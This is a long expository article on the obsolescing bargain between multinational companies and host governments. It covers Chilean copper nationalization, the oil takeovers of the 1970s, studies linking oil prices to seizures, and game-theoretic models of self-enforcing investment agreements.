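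Each side has goals, resources and constraints. A resource is worth whatever the other side would give up to get it, which depends on how much that side needs it and whether it has an alternative. The value of a side's resources determines its potential bargaining power, but earlier contracts, international agreements and pressure from other groups can prevent it from using all of that power. The side that comes closer to its goals wins, though both can win. The model also allows for more than two parties. In Canada, the three big American car makers were already insiders when Asian manufacturers arrived. The new entrants' arrival set off further rounds of bargaining in which both groups sought favourable treatment.

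The political bargaining model describes most dealings between companies and governments better than Vernon's thesis does, but it predicts less. Vernon's thesis implies that terms will move against the company after it invests. The political bargaining model lists factors to examine, and almost any outcome can fit the list afterwards, since one can always suppose that the winner had better resources or fewer constraints. Bennett and Sharpe had warned against judging power only by who won.

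The wider model limits the scope of Vernon's thesis without replacing it, because whether the two lead to the same conclusion depends on the facts of a project. A mining company whose 1,000 is in the ground, and from which the state needs nothing more, has few resources left to bargain with, so the wider model leads to Vernon's conclusion. It leads to the opposite conclusion for a car maker that keeps the design of its next model at headquarters.

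Eden and colleagues called the obsolescing bargain a "useful but rare case". It is certainly rare among all negotiations between companies and governments, but it could still be common for mines and oilfields. Eden and colleagues also acknowledged that Russia and Venezuela had both acted against foreign companies within the previous year.

### What Vernon said later

Vernon continued to defend the obsolescing bargain. In an essay for business executives (1980), he called it a key factor in political risk. He admitted in 1981, however, that he had failed to anticipate the oil crisis of 1973–74. He also disliked seeing his hypotheses treated as laws. In an essay for UNCTAD's *Transnational Corporations* (1999), he wrote that he had meant his best-known idea, the product cycle, which explains how production moves abroad as a product matures, only for particular circumstances in a particular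 period.

Vernon's last book, *In the Hurricane's Eye* (1998), treated the friendly relations of the 1990s as a lull. Eden writes that by then he was applying the obsolescing bargain well beyond natural resources. Governments offered tax cuts and subsidies to attract investment and jobs, and once the company had arrived, they asked, "What have you done for me lately?" Kobrin's results give little reason to expect such demands to go far in high-technology manufacturing, and demanding more jobs is much less severe than expropriation.

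Vernon's worry about Asian utilities was better founded. Governments with little experience of foreign owners were opening large, expensive projects to them. A power station cannot move, and it sells to local customers who vote, so it has little of the protection that a car maker gets from its export network. Vernon feared that public insurance against political risk was encouraging companies to invest too quickly. He also expected little help from investment treaties, which he thought promised little and were easy to breach. *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* maintains, however, that such treaties now protect investors from renegotiation.

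## The nationalizations of the 1960s and 1970s

Seventy-six developing countries took over at least 1,535 foreign-owned firms between 1960 and 1976, or about 4.4 percent of the foreign-owned stock in those countries. The figures come from Stephen Kobrin, who later tested Vernon's thesis on American factories. *Foreign enterprise and forced divestment in LDCs* (Kobrin, 1980) described expropriation as one of several policies by which a host state tries to make a subsidiary serve national goals instead of its parent's global strategy. On this view, a government may seize a firm to control it as well as to take its profits.

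The total value of the seized property is unknown. Even for American investments, complete figures were virtually impossible to obtain, according to GAO's *Nationalizations and Expropriations of U.S. Direct Private Foreign Investment* (1977), a report by the auditors of the US Congress. Counting firms is misleading because it gives a tea estate the same weight as a giant copper company. Kobrin therefore also counted acts, defining an act as the forced divestment of any number of firms in one industry, in one country, in one year. If a government takes 200 tea estates in a year, that counts as one act, and so does the seizure of a single oil company.

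The annual number of expropriation acts was below ten at the start of the 1960s, began to climb in the middle of the decade and peaked at 83 in 1975. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, extended the count to 1985 and found 598 acts in all. Just 28 governments, out of more than 300 that held power in the countries studied, carried out 374 of them. Bucheli and Decker, in *Expropriations of foreign property and political alliances*, place most of the early seizures in Asia and the great majority of those from 1967 onward in Africa and Latin America. In their figures, mines, oilfields and farms made up about 40 percent of expropriations in the two decades, manufacturing 27 percent, finance 12 percent and trade 5 percent.

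There were many more factories than mines to seize, which helps explain why manufacturing's share looks high for an industry in which bargains supposedly hold. Jodice (1980), in *Sources of change in Third World regimes for foreign direct investment, 1968–1976*, corrected for this by dividing each industry's share of seizures by its share of foreign investment. The same calculation on Kobrin's figures puts mining first, followed by oil, agriculture, public utilities, banking and trade, with manufacturing near the bottom. This is roughly the order Vernon's thesis predicts.

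### Chilean copper, 1955–1971

Two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda, dominated Chilean copper. Kennecott's main mine, El Teniente, dated from 1904 and Anaconda's Chuquicamata from 1912, so the original investment had been sunk for decades when Chile took the mines. *Expropriation Without Compensation* (Edwards 2025) reports that in the late 1950s, taxes and fees from the large mines provided over 80 percent of the government's foreign-currency revenue.

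Chile tightened its terms for the copper companies, eased them, and then tightened them again. It raised taxes on their gross profits from under 30 percent in 1940 to over 70 percent in 1954, and output stagnated. In 1955 a law called the New Treatment tied the tax rate to output. A company that kept output below a set level paid 75 percent, and the rate fell in steps to 50 percent for one that doubled its output. Anaconda opened a new mine, El Salvador, but Kennecott made no major investment at El Teniente. Chile raised taxes again in 1960, and the companies then refused to invest more unless Chile guaranteed the 1955 terms for 20 years.

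Chile's President Eduardo Frei, elected in 1964, gave the copper companies a 20-year guarantee against tax increases, and in exchange the state became a partner. In 1967 it bought 51 percent of Kennecott's El Teniente mine. The mine had a book value of $72 million, but independent consultants valued it at $244 million, and the two sides agreed to revalue the assets to $285 million. Kennecott kept the management and lent the joint venture money to expand. Anaconda at first refused to sell.

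Copper prices then soared, and the two companies' combined profits rose from about $35 million in 1961 to $180 million in 1969. The left argued that Chile would have received the whole windfall if it had nationalized the mines outright. The 20-year guarantee ended after two years, in 1969, when Anaconda agreed to sell 51 percent of Chuquicamata and El Salvador and a quarter of a new mine, Exótica, for $197 million in government bonds. New tax rules also gave Chile 91 percent of the revenue from prices above a set level.

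Salvador Allende, a Marxist, won Chile's presidency in 1970 on a promise to nationalize the mines. His lawyers chose a constitutional amendment because it would automatically annul the contracts of 1967 and 1969. Congress passed it unanimously in July 1971. The conservatives voted for it after adding language that limited it to the large copper mines, so it could not apply to farms or factories.

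### The "excess profits" deduction

Allende's chief lawyer, Eduardo Novoa, argued that a state owes market value when it expropriates a single truck or factory, but only "adequate" compensation, which may be nothing, when it nationalizes a whole industry. The amendment set the starting point at book value, the cost of the assets minus depreciation. The comptroller general, Chile's independent auditor, then subtracted defective equipment, mineral rights and any revaluation made after 1964. After that, the president could deduct all or part of the "excess profits" earned since 1955. Allende's advisers had proposed counting annual profits above 10 percent of book value as excess, but he chose 12 percent, hoping the companies and Washington would see this as a gesture of goodwill.

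Edwards gives the official figures, in millions of dollars:

| | Chuquicamata | El Salvador | El Teniente |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book value | 242.0 | 68.4 | 318.8 |
| Mineral rights and defective equipment | −18.5 | −6.0 | −20.7 |
| Revaluation of 1967 | none | none | −198.5 |
| Excess profits | −300.0 | −64.0 | −410.0 |
| Result | −76.5 | −1.6 | −310.4 |

On paper the companies owed Chile almost $390 million. Only two new mines that had no excess profits, Exótica and Andina, qualified for compensation.

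A deduction that adds up over many years can easily exceed the value of a mine. If a mine has a constant book value of 100 and earns 20 a year, of which 8 counts as excess, the deduction for the 16 years from 1955 to 1970 is 128, and the owner ends up in debt. The deduction equals the book value at a profit rate of about 18 percent. The state copper company, Codelco, put Anaconda's average rate in Chile at 20.2 percent and Kennecott's at 34.8 percent.

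The calculation was especially harsh for Kennecott, which protested that its "excess" profits of $410 million were greater than its total income from El Teniente over the period, which it put at $253 million. This was partly because Codelco divided recent profits by the mine's old book value and ignored the 1967 revaluation. The profit rate in the best year was 205.5 percent by this method, against 77.5 percent on the revalued figure. Chile had accepted the revaluation when it bought its 51 percent of the mine, but now rejected it both to lower the mine's value and to raise the rate of profit.

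The companies did earn more in Chile than elsewhere. For 1955–59, Anaconda's reports to the New York Stock Exchange show an average return of 12.5 percent in Chile and 7.9 percent worldwide. Codelco's estimate for Chile in those years was 22 percent. Part of the difference compensated investors for risk. If an investor can earn 11.6 percent safely elsewhere, and faces a 10 percent chance each year in Chile of a seizure that pays half the property's value, Chile has to offer about 17.5 percent to be equally attractive. (Edwards uses this example and gives 22 percent, but the formula in the paper yields 17.5.) A state that later confiscates all returns above 12 percent takes back the premium that investors required because it might seize their property.

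Edwards argues that relatively minor corrections would have produced some compensation and less conflict with the United States. With a 14 percent threshold, the 1967 revaluation restored and a more realistic valuation, compensation for the three mines would have totaled between $85 million and $182 million. The higher threshold alone makes the result positive for Anaconda's mines. For El Teniente, the result stays about $91 million below zero even with the higher threshold and the revaluation restored, unless one also abandons book value, the basis of the Chilean method.

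### How Chile fared against the companies

The amendment set up a special tribunal for complaints, but the tribunal ruled that it could not review the president's deduction. According to *Chile*, a collection of articles on the Allende years, the head of the Supreme Court dissented, arguing that the amendment did give the tribunal that power. Kennecott then tried to seize the proceeds of copper sales through European courts, while Anaconda had Chilean mining equipment seized in the United States.

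According to *Chile*, US policy was to refuse new aid and oppose international loans to any country that expropriated significant American property without taking reasonable steps to compensate the owners. World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank lending to Chile virtually stopped. But President Nixon had decided to try to keep Allende from office in September 1970, ten months before the amendment nationalizing the mines, so Chile might have lost much of this credit even if it had paid for them.

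After General Augusto Pinochet overthrew Allende in September 1973, the new government wanted good relations with the United States and settled with both companies within about a year. Anaconda received $253 million of the $325 million it claimed, which included money still owed for the 1969 purchase. Kennecott received $68 million of the $276 million it claimed. The government kept the mines in state hands, although it sold off much else.

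### Why power had shifted

In *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence* (1975), the best-known study of the Chilean case, the political scientist Theodore Moran describes a reaction against *dependencia*, the realization that a nation's fate depended on decisions by outsiders it could not control. Chile could not plan its budget, its foreign exchange or its social programs without guessing what two companies in New York would do.

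In Moran's account, Chile became able to take control of its copper industry by learning how the business worked. The government set up a Copper Department in 1955, and its officials gradually came to understand taxes, costs and world markets. As they did, Chile went from seeking a larger share of the profits to seeking ownership. Meanwhile, conservative landowners, who had long defended the foreign companies, became much less willing to do so when the US government began to promote land reform in the 1960s.

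Kennecott insured its position with a US government agency and gave customers and banks in Europe and Japan a stake in El Teniente's future output, so that seizing the mine would bring Chile into conflict with more than one company. Anaconda paid for its own expansion and had little such protection. Chile still seized El Teniente in 1971 without compensating Kennecott, but it kept repaying its loan from Kennecott while it stopped paying its debt to Anaconda for the 1969 purchase.

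Chile's case supports Vernon's thesis with some amendments. Terms improved for the companies when Chile wanted new investment, in 1955 and 1967, and worsened once the need seemed to have passed. Sunk capital alone cannot explain the nationalization of 1971, because the mines had been just as immovable in the early 1950s, when a price boom during the Korean War led Chile to take over copper sales but not the mines. Chile's growing knowledge of the industry fits the timing better, but the first years of state ownership suggest that the country had learned less than it thought. Inexperienced managers took over, strikes became more frequent (46 at Chuquicamata in 1972), and about 95 percent of imported spare parts came from the United States, where Chile could now get little credit.

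Chile may also have misjudged the market. Gall, a journalist, reports Moran's argument that Chile took the mines just as new mines elsewhere and the end of wartime demand were making copper abundant. When copper was scarce, buyers had been willing to accept almost any seller. Prices rose sharply in 1973 and 1974 but soon fell again.

### Oil: Libya and Iraq

In the Persian Gulf, the oil companies had for decades decided how much to pump and set the "posted price" on which they paid tax. Libya did the most to end this. Muammar Qaddafi took power there in a coup in September 1969, and in 1970 his government put pressure on Occidental, a fairly small American company, by ordering it to cut production. Occidental got nearly all its oil outside the United States from Libya, so unlike the largest companies, it could not make up for lost Libyan oil with oil from elsewhere. It accepted a higher posted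 price and tax rate, and the other companies soon gave way too.

In December 1971 Libya seized BP's half of the Sarir field in retaliation for Britain's failure to stop Iran from occupying three islands in the Gulf. In 1973 it seized the other half from the American oilman Nelson Bunker Hunt. It also took 51 percent of most other foreign producers that year. Many of the companies stayed on as minority partners, so Libya did not need to know how to run every oilfield.

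Iraq had begun earlier, in 1961, when it took back nearly all the territory of the Iraq Petroleum Company, a consortium of Western firms, leaving the company only the fields already in production. In June 1972, after the consortium cut output at its main field, Kirkuk, Iraq nationalized the field. Iran had found few buyers for its nationalized oil in 1951, but Iraq had signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union in the spring of 1972, and it divided its opponents by letting the consortium's French member keep buying oil on favourable terms.

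### Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela

Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela took over their oil industries by negotiation. Kuwait acquired 60 percent of the Kuwait Oil Company in 1974 and paid BP and Gulf about $50 million for the rest in 1975, a small fraction of what they had wanted. Saudi Arabia bought into Aramco, the consortium of American companies that produced its oil, in stages between 1973 and 1980. The companies accepted low prices for their assets partly because they mainly needed oil to sell, and the new owners still wanted their tankers, refineries and customers.

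Venezuela's takeover of its oil industry had support across the political spectrum. Bucheli and Decker describe how a centre-right government nationalized natural gas in 1970 and announced that the state would own the oilfields by 1983. Venezuela already had a large middle class with the skills to run the industry. As oil prices rose, both main parties came to support an earlier date, and the state took over in January 1976. It paid about $1 billion and hired the former owners as contractors. This is a slow version of the obsolescing bargain, in which a state takes over the technical work before it takes ownership.

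### Why so many governments acted at once

Sunk capital and learning explain why mines and oilfields were exposed, but not why so many governments acted in the same decade. Countries should learn at different rates, in particular. Kennedy adds that Iran had unusually good control over foreign companies before its 1979 revolution and could have regulated them. The revolutionaries seized them anyway because they wanted to get rid of the shah's foreign allies.

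New governments partly explain the nationalizations. The 28 governments Kennedy studied had each seized foreign firms in all major sectors of the economy. Sixteen had come to power by coup or revolution in countries that depended heavily on foreigners, usually former colonies, and three more had fought violent struggles for independence. Leaders who had overthrown a regime saw little reason to honour its contracts. Another seven, including Allende's, took power peacefully. The remaining two, those of Morocco and Trinidad and Tobago, fit neither pattern and seem to have been trying to appease radicals.

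Kennedy also compares Allende with three elected leaders in Argentina, Bolivia and Brazil who were drawn to state ownership but did not seize foreign firms on this scale. Foreigners still owned Chile's copper, while in the other three countries they had never controlled the most important natural resources or had already lost them.

General political turmoil is a weaker explanation. Jodice had reported that internal war was among the best predictors of expropriation in 50 developing countries. When Minor repeated the analysis with published data in *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, internal war explained only about 6.5 percent of the variation between countries. Political violence had declined in 35 of the 50. Unstable export earnings predicted seizures better. Minor also points out that a takeover can be orderly. In August 1969, Zambia's president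 invited foreign copper companies to sell the state 51 percent of their shares. Company officials had discussed such a scheme at the Zambian Economics Club eight months earlier and raised only technical questions.

### High prices and the decision to seize

A price boom gives a state more reason to seize a company because it raises the company's value. But a tax that rises with the price would also capture the windfall, and it would leave an efficient company in charge. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) try to explain why governments nationalize instead.

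They answer that the tax agreement has to be self-enforcing, and a boom can make an immediate seizure worth more to the government than the future income from an efficient company. In the mine example, the state could earn a total of 1,200 by running the mine alone. If a seizure would cost the state 600 in lost loans and later investment, seizing the mine would bring it a net 600. The agreed tax brings 800, so the state leaves the company alone. If the ore price then doubles and the cost of a seizure stays the same, seizing the mine would bring 1,800, while even a tax that kept pace with profits would bring only 1,600. The state could demand a still higher tax, but a company that expects this has little reason to cut costs or look for new ore.

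To test the idea, they extended Kobrin's data on expropriations of foreign-owned oil producers around the world. They counted 73 between 1960 and 2002, according to a VoxEU summary of an earlier version of the paper, and the published article covers 1960–2006. Using data for each country and year, they examined whether seizures were more likely when the oil price was above its long-run trend and when political institutions were weak, as measured by constraints on the executive and the level of democracy. They also compared each country with itself over time to remove the effect of fixed differences between countries, such as geology or colonial history.

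Seizures were more likely when oil was expensive and when a country's institutions were weaker than at other times. Most of the 73 seizures took place in the 1970s, and they almost stopped when oil prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s.

Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, reached similar conclusions with a different measure, dating each nationalization by the year in which a state set up a majority state-owned national oil company. The study covered 62 oil producers from 1945 to 2005. A rise in the oil price from its average to three standard deviations above it, a very large shock, increased the estimated annual chance of nationalization from about 1 percent to 4 percent. Going from full autocracy to full democracy reduced the chance from 3 percent to less than 1 percent. Joining OPEC, the oil exporters' organization founded in 1960, increased it from 1 percent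 to just under 5 percent, although countries that already wanted more control may have been the ones that joined.

The dates of nationalization are sometimes debatable. Canada counts as a nationalizer from 1975 because it set up Petro-Canada, which was very different from what happened in Iraq. Still, two studies that define nationalization differently reach similar conclusions about prices and institutions, which makes the result more convincing.

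Higher oil prices may have been a result of host states' growing control as well as a cause of it. The oil price quadrupled in 1973–74 partly because host states had taken control of prices and output from the companies. Libya forced its first concessions from the companies in 1970, before that increase.

### Imitation and weaker home states

Mahdavi also found that a country was more likely to nationalize its oil in the year after other countries had done so, particularly those in its own region. The effect was small after two years. One reason may be that the first state to act bears most of the risk of retaliation and shows the rest what they can get away with. Governments also copied each other's institutions. But neighbours often face the same pressures, so a run of seizures in one region could have a common cause that the statistics don't account for.

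The retreat of the home states after 1967 is a likely cause of the wave of expropriations. It also helps explain why high raw-material prices in the early 1950s led to higher taxes but no comparable wave. It cannot be the only cause, because the number of expropriations had begun to rise by the mid-1960s, and Chile seized its mines while the US government was actively working against Allende.

The effects of prices and weaker home states are hard to separate because both changed within a few years. The evidence for prices is stronger, since prices rose and fell several times and seizures followed, while the large drop in interventions by home states happened only once. But high prices give a government a reason to seize foreign property only if it expects to keep it, and after 1967 more governments had reason to expect that.

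### What host states gained and lost

The most lasting gain was control of oil. By 2012, national oil companies held between 73 and 95 percent of the world's reserves, depending on how one counts fields shared with private firms. Mahdavi traces most of these companies to the nationalizations of the 1970s. States that had received a tax on a price set by foreigners could now decide how much to pump and keep most of the profit. Autocratic rulers also gained a large income that did not depend on taxing their citizens.

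Expropriation usually reduced efficiency. Guriev and co-authors write on VoxEU that past oil expropriations lowered output and national income, because the multinationals had more skilled staff and operated on a larger scale. Kennedy likewise concludes that the economic results of mass expropriation were generally negative, even though aid from socialist countries lessened the harm. Among the copper nationalizations, observers usually count Chile's as a success and those of Zambia, Zaire and Peru as failures.

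Even in Chile the financial gain is uncertain. Between 1967 and 2022, the treasury received about $130 billion more from Codelco and its predecessors than it paid in, at 2022 prices. Private owners with the same output and costs would have paid roughly $64 billion in taxes. But the state paid for the mines early and earned much of the money after 2004, when copper prices soared. A government that discounted future income at more than about 11 percent a year would have done better to tax private owners. Taxing them would also have been better if they could have run the mines about 4.5 percent more cheaply. Neither calculation includes the credit lost and production disrupted under Allende, or the value that Chileans placed on owning their copper.

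Within host states, the gains often went to groups the government wanted as allies. Bucheli and Decker find that organized labour backed the main Latin American takeovers, and that state oil companies in Mexico and Venezuela became important sources of jobs for the ruling parties. In Ghana and Nigeria, governments mostly made foreign owners sell shares to local citizens, a policy known as indigenization. Small traders, managers and rich investors gained most. By some estimates, about twenty individuals and families bought most of the shares that Nigeria's first indigenization decree put on sale in 1972.

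## Agreements that enforce themselves, and the decline of seizures in the 1980s

Kennedy reports that the annual number of expropriation acts peaked in 1975 and dropped sharply in the first half of the 1980s. Using new data on developing countries, Minor (1994) found in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992* that the decline had continued into the 1990s. Revolutionary Iran was an exception, seizing foreign firms throughout its economy in 1979–80.

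The law explains little of the decline in seizures. Treaties to protect investors existed by then, but few investors had tested one. Paltseva and colleagues date the emergence of international arbitration cases to the early 1980s, when the number of seizures was already falling. Thomas and Worrall point out that even a tribunal's judgment could not make a host state pay more compensation than it was willing to. Western governments had not gone back to intervening as often as they did before 1967, either.

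### Fewer reasons to seize

A shortage of targets helps explain why seizures declined in mining and oil, where Kobrin noted that governments had nationalized almost all the most politically important mines and oilfields by 1976. It doesn't explain the decline in other industries, since the firms in Kobrin's count made up only 4.4 percent of the foreign-owned stock. *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility* (Eaton and Gersovitz 1982) cites a much higher estimate, that developing countries took about a fifth of all foreign investment between 1956 and 1972 without compensation. According to Thomas and Worrall, most of that was in Cuba. By either estimate, governments still had plenty of foreign property left to take.

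Kobrin attributed the decline mainly to the growing skills of host governments. A state with good tax inspectors and engineers can regulate a foreign company and doesn't need to own it. But the same skills also help a state run a mine alone, which is one reason Chile took over its copper. The explanation also doesn't fit revolutionary Iran. Kennedy thinks skills mattered because they made countries feel less dependent on foreigners.

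There is better evidence for low commodity prices as an explanation, since Guriev and colleagues found a link between oil prices and seizures. In the example of the mine, if the ore price halves, the state would earn only 600 by running the mine alone, so it gains nothing from a seizure that costs it 600 in lost loans and later investment. Thomas and Worrall add that a glut of raw materials made host states more eager for a foreign partner to share the losses. But copper and oil prices have less to do with the safety of banks and factories.

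Many governments had also borrowed heavily and needed new capital, so they could not risk frightening investors. Kennedy doubts that this need could restrain them for long, because dependence on foreigners had provoked the mass seizures and debt increased that dependence. President Alan García of Peru, for example, limited debt payments to 10 percent of export earnings, expropriated the oil company Belco and in 1987 nationalized the domestic banks. Foreign banks feared that they would be next, but García left them alone.

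Minor added that many developing countries had begun to protect foreign investors by law and to sell off state companies, and that a government selling companies has little wish to acquire more. But Argentina was preparing to privatize its state oil company, YPF, and Kennedy thought that foreign control of such an industry could set off a new reaction. Minor replied that only about 10 percent of privatized enterprises were going to private foreign investors, and that governments would be slow to take back firms they had already failed to run well. His argument was reasonable for the near future, but it is less useful for explaining the early 1980s, because the sales he and Kennedy discuss mostly came at the end of the decade or later.

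All these explanations concern the host state's motives, but companies may also have changed their behavior so that governments had less to gain from a seizure. Eaton and Gersovitz argue that if everyone had perfect foresight, no seizure would ever take place, because investors would never put in enough to make one worthwhile. The threat of seizure would still do harm by keeping investment low, so a decade without seizures does not prove that investors felt safe.

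### What the state loses when it seizes

In Eaton and Gersovitz's model, a foreign investor brings capital and management, and the state can seize only the capital. Management includes technical knowledge, organization and access to markets abroad. After a seizure the managers leave and no other foreigners replace them, so the state weighs the captured equipment against the loss of the people who know how to use it. Investors keep their investment just below the amount at which the state would gain from a seizure.

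Training local managers can therefore reduce foreign investment, and perhaps even national income, because it makes a seizure less costly for the host state.

A state can benefit from a penalty on its own misconduct. Suppose a state could gain 1,200 by seizing a mine, but no company will agree to pay more than 1,000 in tax. Nobody builds the mine, because the state would gain more by seizing it than by taxing it. A penalty of 200 for seizure would cut the state's gain to 1,000. If several companies are competing for the mine, the state can then collect the full 1,000 in tax, where before it got nothing. But if only one company is able to build the mine, a heavier penalty helps the company at the state's expense. With a penalty of 700, the state would gain only 500 from a seizure, so the company needs to pay only 500 in tax. The oil companies' position in the 1950s was closer to this second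 case, because a few of them dominated the trade and had naval backing.

The threat to withdraw managers works only if companies carry it out, and Eaton and Gersovitz assume that companies do so to protect their reputations. They also study only a single round of investment, which they justify for a state that cares little about the future or changes its government too often to acquire a reputation.

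### The condition for keeping a promise

Thomas and Worrall made future investment the main restraint. In the basic version of their model, a company invests in the host state every year and the equipment wears out within the year. The state then either collects the agreed tax or takes all the revenue. If it takes everything, the company never comes back. Paltseva and colleagues added the possibility that something outside the agreement, such as a good court or a foreign navy, stops the seizure. The state then keeps its word if

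δV(t+1) ≥ (1 − e)[r(I) − T]

The right-hand side is what the state can expect to gain from a seizure. An investment of I brings in revenue of r(I), and T is the agreed tax, which the state would have received anyway. Outside enforcement stops the seizure with probability e, so it succeeds with probability 1 − e. On the left, V(t+1) is the value, as of next year, of everything the state will receive from then on if it keeps to the agreement. The state's patience is δ, a number between zero and one. A state with a δ of 0.8 values a dollar next year at 80 cents today.

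Suppose that revenue is twice the square root of the investment, or r = 2√I, and that the terms stay the same every year. Extra investment then pays for itself until I reaches 1, where revenue is 2 and the two sides have a surplus of 1 to divide. At a δ of 0.8, the state's future taxes are worth 5T next year and 4T today. Without outside enforcement, 4T has to be at least 2 − T, so the tax must be at least 0.4, which leaves the company with at most 0.6.

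The company can do slightly better by investing less, because the state is less tempted to seize a smaller investment, so a smaller tax is enough to prevent seizure. If the company invests 0.64, revenue is 1.6, a tax of 0.32 is enough, and the company earns 0.64. The total surplus falls from 1 to 0.96.

| Patience (δ) | Outside enforcement (e) | Tax needed to protect an investment of 1 | Company's profit at that tax | Company's most profitable constant investment | Profit from it |
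|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

If enforcement works 80 percent of the time, a patient state needs only about a quarter of the tax. Most of the benefit of enforcement therefore goes to the company, at least where the company can set the terms. Without outside enforcement, the efficient investment of 1 requires a δ of at least 0.5. An impatient state with a δ of 0.4 would have to receive 1.2 a year to leave that investment alone, which is more than the whole surplus, so the company invests only 0.16.

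### Why delay helps

Constant terms are simple, but backloading can make one or both sides better off without hurting either. Backloading means shifting investment, output or payments to later years, so that the state always has more to lose from a seizure. For example, a company dealing with the patient state without outside enforcement might pay no tax in the first year and more tax afterwards.

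| | Constant terms | One tax-free year |
|---|---|---|
| First year: investment | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| First year: tax | 0.32 | 0 |
| Later years: investment | 0.64 | 1 |
| Later years: tax | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Value of the whole agreement to the state | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Value of the whole agreement to the company | 3.20 | 3.36 |

The state gives up 0.32 in the first year and gets an extra 0.08 in every later year. At its level of patience, the gain exactly offsets the loss. From the second year on, the state would lose more future income by seizing the investment, so the company can raise its investment to 1 without tempting the state to seize it. The larger investment pays for the larger tax.

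A company that could dictate the terms would go further. Its best plan is to invest only 0.28 in the first year, 0.43 in the second and 0.67 in the third, paying no tax in those years, and then to invest 1 a year and pay about 0.41 a year in tax. This plan is worth 3.61 to the company but only 1.05 to the state, so a host government has reason to be suspicious when a company with no rivals proposes a long tax holiday. Outside enforcement makes the division still more unequal. When e is 0.8, investment reaches 1 in the second year, but the company's best plan is worth only 0.32 to the state.

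Thomas and Worrall prove that under the company's best plan, investment never falls, and it rises until it is efficient or the company no longer makes a profit. Their model also includes good and bad years. In a good year the state could seize more revenue, so the company may have to promise the state more in future, and those promises then make a larger investment safe.

In Vernon's account of the obsolescing bargain, the terms turn against the company because the state has gained the upper hand, whereas in Thomas and Worrall's model both sides planned the change and no one has broken a promise. A tax increase on an old factory is therefore not by itself evidence of a hold-up. Thomas and Worrall conclude that the host state's share should tend to rise in manufacturing too, which conflicts with Kobrin's finding for American factories. Their model also gives one reason for tax holidays. Another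 is that a productive country may offer a tax holiday to signal that it is productive, because companies will stay when it later raises taxes to recover the cost.

Some real agreements followed this pattern. In the early 1970s, "fade-in" agreements, which gradually transferred ownership to the host country, became popular. The Andean Pact, a group of South American countries, required new foreign firms to sell 51 percent of their shares over 15 to 20 years. Companies also deliberately held back investment. In 1981, after Canada introduced its National Energy Program and oil prices fell, Imperial Oil cancelled a large oil sands project at Cold Lake. It later resumed the project in six stages. "We want to make sure the incentives are still there," an executive explained, according to an earlier study that Thomas and Worrall quote. They also cite evidence that chemical companies built in stages,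 even when engineering and cost favoured building all at once, so that they would have something new to offer if the host government pressured them.

### Evidence from oil and gas fields

Paltseva and colleagues looked for backloading in data on 7,450 oil and gas fields that began production between 1960 and 1999. The data come from Rystad Energy, an energy research firm. The fields belonged to 144 companies from OECD countries, and each company operated both in countries with strong institutions and in countries with weak ones. They measured the strength of a country's institutions by how tightly it constrained its chief executive between 1950 and 1975.

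For each field, they counted the years it took to produce 66 percent of its output over a 35-year period. On average this took about 14 years in countries with strong institutions and 16 in countries with weak ones. The gap could have many causes, such as geology or corruption, so they combined three comparisons: fields that started before 1970 against later ones, countries with weak institutions against those with strong ones, and American, British and French companies against others. If military intervention by those three powers had been protecting contracts until the late 1960s, their companies should have slowed production most in countries with weak institutions.

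After 1970, American, British and French companies took about four years longer to start production in countries with weak institutions, relative to countries with strong ones. For other companies the change was about half a year. The three-way comparison, which also accounts for anything that affected a whole country or a whole company at a given time, gives a delay of two years. Companies from elsewhere had already been slow to produce in weakly governed countries before 1967, so the American, British and French companies seem to have begun to behave like companies that had never had a great power behind them.

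The three-way comparison controls for OPEC members' limits on output in the 1970s, provided those limits applied equally to all foreign companies in a country. The estimates have other weaknesses. They use only the roughly 2,700 fields that started by 1980, because arbitration may have replaced some of the need for backloading after that. The figure for the other companies is so imprecise that it is also consistent with a delay of four years. The data also measure what companies produced, which may differ from what they had agreed with the government, so disputes and threats of seizure could have caused some of the slow production.

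The evidence on taxes is mixed. In countries with weak institutions, the first tax payment from American, British and French fields came about five years later than before, relative to countries with strong institutions. In the three-way comparison the delay is 2.7 years, but the margin of error easily includes zero. The host states' share of oil profits rose more clearly, by about 20 percentage points in countries with weak institutions relative to the others.

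Paltseva and colleagues estimate that slower production cost each of these countries more than $1 billion a year in revenue, but that their larger share of profits more than made up for it. The estimate assumes a constant oil price of $75 a barrel and an interest rate of 10 percent; a lower rate would make the delay less costly. Besides backloading, companies also protected themselves by favouring countries with strong institutions. Until 1967, countries with weak and strong institutions had awarded similar numbers of licences to exploit oil and gas fields, but after that those with strong institutions awarded more.

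Part of the change later reversed in three Gulf states. After the Iranian revolution, the United States stationed troops in Oman in 1980, the United Arab Emirates in 1982 and Qatar in 1994, with each government's consent. Fields that started just after the troops arrived reached the 66 percent mark sooner than fields that started just before, and the governments' share of profits fell. The model implies this if the troops made a seizure less likely to succeed. However, troops invited by a government seem unlikely to turn on it over an oil contract. The governments may instead have had more to lose from a seizure, because they now relied on the United States for their defence. With only three countries, the change could also be due to the kind of field that companies happened to develop next.

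Backloading could have contributed to the decline in seizures, since the slower production pattern began with fields that started in 1971, a few years before seizures peaked. But the oilfield study does not test whether slower fields were less likely to be seized. There is more direct evidence that low prices mattered.

### Where such agreements fail

A self-enforcing agreement can't have a last year that both sides know in advance. In that year the state would have no future income to protect, so it would take everything, and a company that foresaw this would not invest. The state would then have nothing to lose in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. But the agreement can survive if the end date is uncertain. If the state values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, and there is a one in ten chance each year that the project will close, the state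 behaves as if its discount factor, δ, were 0.81.

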